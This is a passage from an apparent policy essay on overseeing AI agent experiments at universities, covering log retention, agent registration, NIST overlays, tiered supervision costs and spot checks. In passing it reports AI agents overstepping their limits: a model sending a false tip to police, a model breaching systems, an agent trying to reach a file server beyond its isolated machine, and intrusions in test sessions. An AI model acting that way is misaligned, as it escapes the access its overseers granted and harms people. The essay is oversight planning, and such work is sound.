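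An executive at the security company Mitiga criticises the same exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The article also reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by one of its models. A university that deleted its logs after 30 days could not properly investigate either kind of case, so keeping them for a year would be safer.

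Other official work supports separate accounts and registration. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes a proposal to give agents their own identities instead of letting them run anonymously on shared credentials. Security agencies in five countries recommend a registry of trusted agents, and TechInformed reports that they want operators to deny access to any agent or key missing from it. The agencies' joint guidance, published by Australia's ASD's ACSC, also tells organisations to consider less risky alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, so a registration form could ask whether an ordinary script would do the job.

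Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop said that isolating one computer may not be enough to stop an agent, because the agent can have access to several connected services. They recommended revoking credentials as part of containment, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that they also warned that an agent's failures may unfold faster than people can react, which is a good reason to pause the weekend run automatically.

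### NIST's missing agent controls and its finished cluster guidance

A university that wants more detailed technical rules might look for a NIST control overlay. An overlay adapts selected controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to a particular kind of system. The university could use one to turn a general requirement, such as limited access, into settings that its staff can check.

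NIST has not yet published an overlay for agents, so a university can't sensibly require researchers to comply with one. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), renamed in October, still lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases. The only overlay text it offers is an annotated outline from January 2026, for AI that makes predictions from historical data. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes agents as systems that plan and act with limited human supervision, but a PI couldn't configure a firewall from that description.

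The guidance for clusters is further along. NIST released the final version of its *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* on 4 May 2026. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapted 60 of NIST's controls for moderate-risk systems to supercomputers and research clusters, where security measures must not slow the machines down too much. The team included staff from the University of Arkansas, the University of Florida and the Ohio Supercomputer Center. In an earlier presentation, *NIST HPC Security Working Group*, Guo (2024) explained that HPC centres often work separately and can't always share sensitive information, so they have had trouble using one another's solutions.

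Research computing offices could use this overlay for the shared systems in Tier 2. Its abstract covers protecting AI models trained on clusters but does not mention agents as users. A university would still need its own rules for approving an agent's jobs and for pausing the agent after a refused request.

### Burden, displacement and paperwork

PIs will object first to the time. If one researcher and one IT employee watched every run, as in the Stanford-led study, 100 runs of 16 hours would require

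100 × 16 × 2 = 3,200 observer hours

That is 80 forty-hour weeks, more than most universities would spend on routine experiments. The observers would also see very little, since Anthropic's search of its own test sessions found about one intrusion in every 47,000 sessions. University experiments may have a different rate, but anyone watching for such rare events would soon lose concentration.

With tiers, most of these runs would not need live observers. Suppose 80 of the 100 runs are in Tier 1 and need 15 minutes of log reading each, 15 are in Tier 2 and need an hour each, and five are in Tier 3 and need two observers throughout. Supervision would then take 20 + 15 + 160 = 195 hours. Registration and testing would add to this, but under the federal practices one risk assessment can cover several runs. If the runs belong to 20 projects and each project spends four hours on registration and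 tests, the total is 275 hours, less than a tenth of the original figure.

These numbers depend heavily on the share of runs in Tier 3. If 50 of the 100 runs needed two live observers, those 50 alone would take 1,600 hours. A department that specialises in attacks on live networks or in self-driving laboratories would therefore need its own budget for supervision.

Strict rules could also push researchers towards private accounts. The student in the example could rent a machine with $400 on a personal credit card and tell nobody. A university can reduce the temptation by lending out workstations it has already tested, paying for approved model use and answering Tier 2 requests within two working days. It could also treat late registration as a minor mistake if no harm has occurred, so a student who started privately has a reason to come forward.

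Refusing university access to unregistered agents would keep them away from confidential data and shared machines, but it would not stop a student from running one on a rented computer with public data. The research office could require a registration number before it reimburses costs or accepts a thesis that relied on an agent, but the office would learn about the run only after it had finished. No baseline can fully solve this problem without monitoring students' private accounts, which would be worse.

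The objection that forms don't prevent accidents is harder to answer. Texas Tech had a chemical safety plan that the PIs had not read in full. In the weekend example, the student would have ticked "isolated machine" in good faith, and only the attempt to reach the file server showed that the machine wasn't isolated. A university should therefore keep the form to a page and spend most of its effort testing the firewall, the logs and the deputy's ability to stop the run.

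Someone should also repeat a sample of the tests. If 20 of 100 registered experiments have a faulty set-up, checking ten at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only one is faulty, the chance is 10%. Spot checks can therefore reveal widespread box-ticking but will often miss a single careless group, so the riskiest experiments need individual checks.

After a year, the university should look at how many tests failed, how long deputies took to stop a trial run, and how many near-miss reports led someone to change a setting. Serious incidents are rare, so a year without one would prove little. The university could delete any question on the form that had never led to a change in an experiment or helped anyone investigate a problem.
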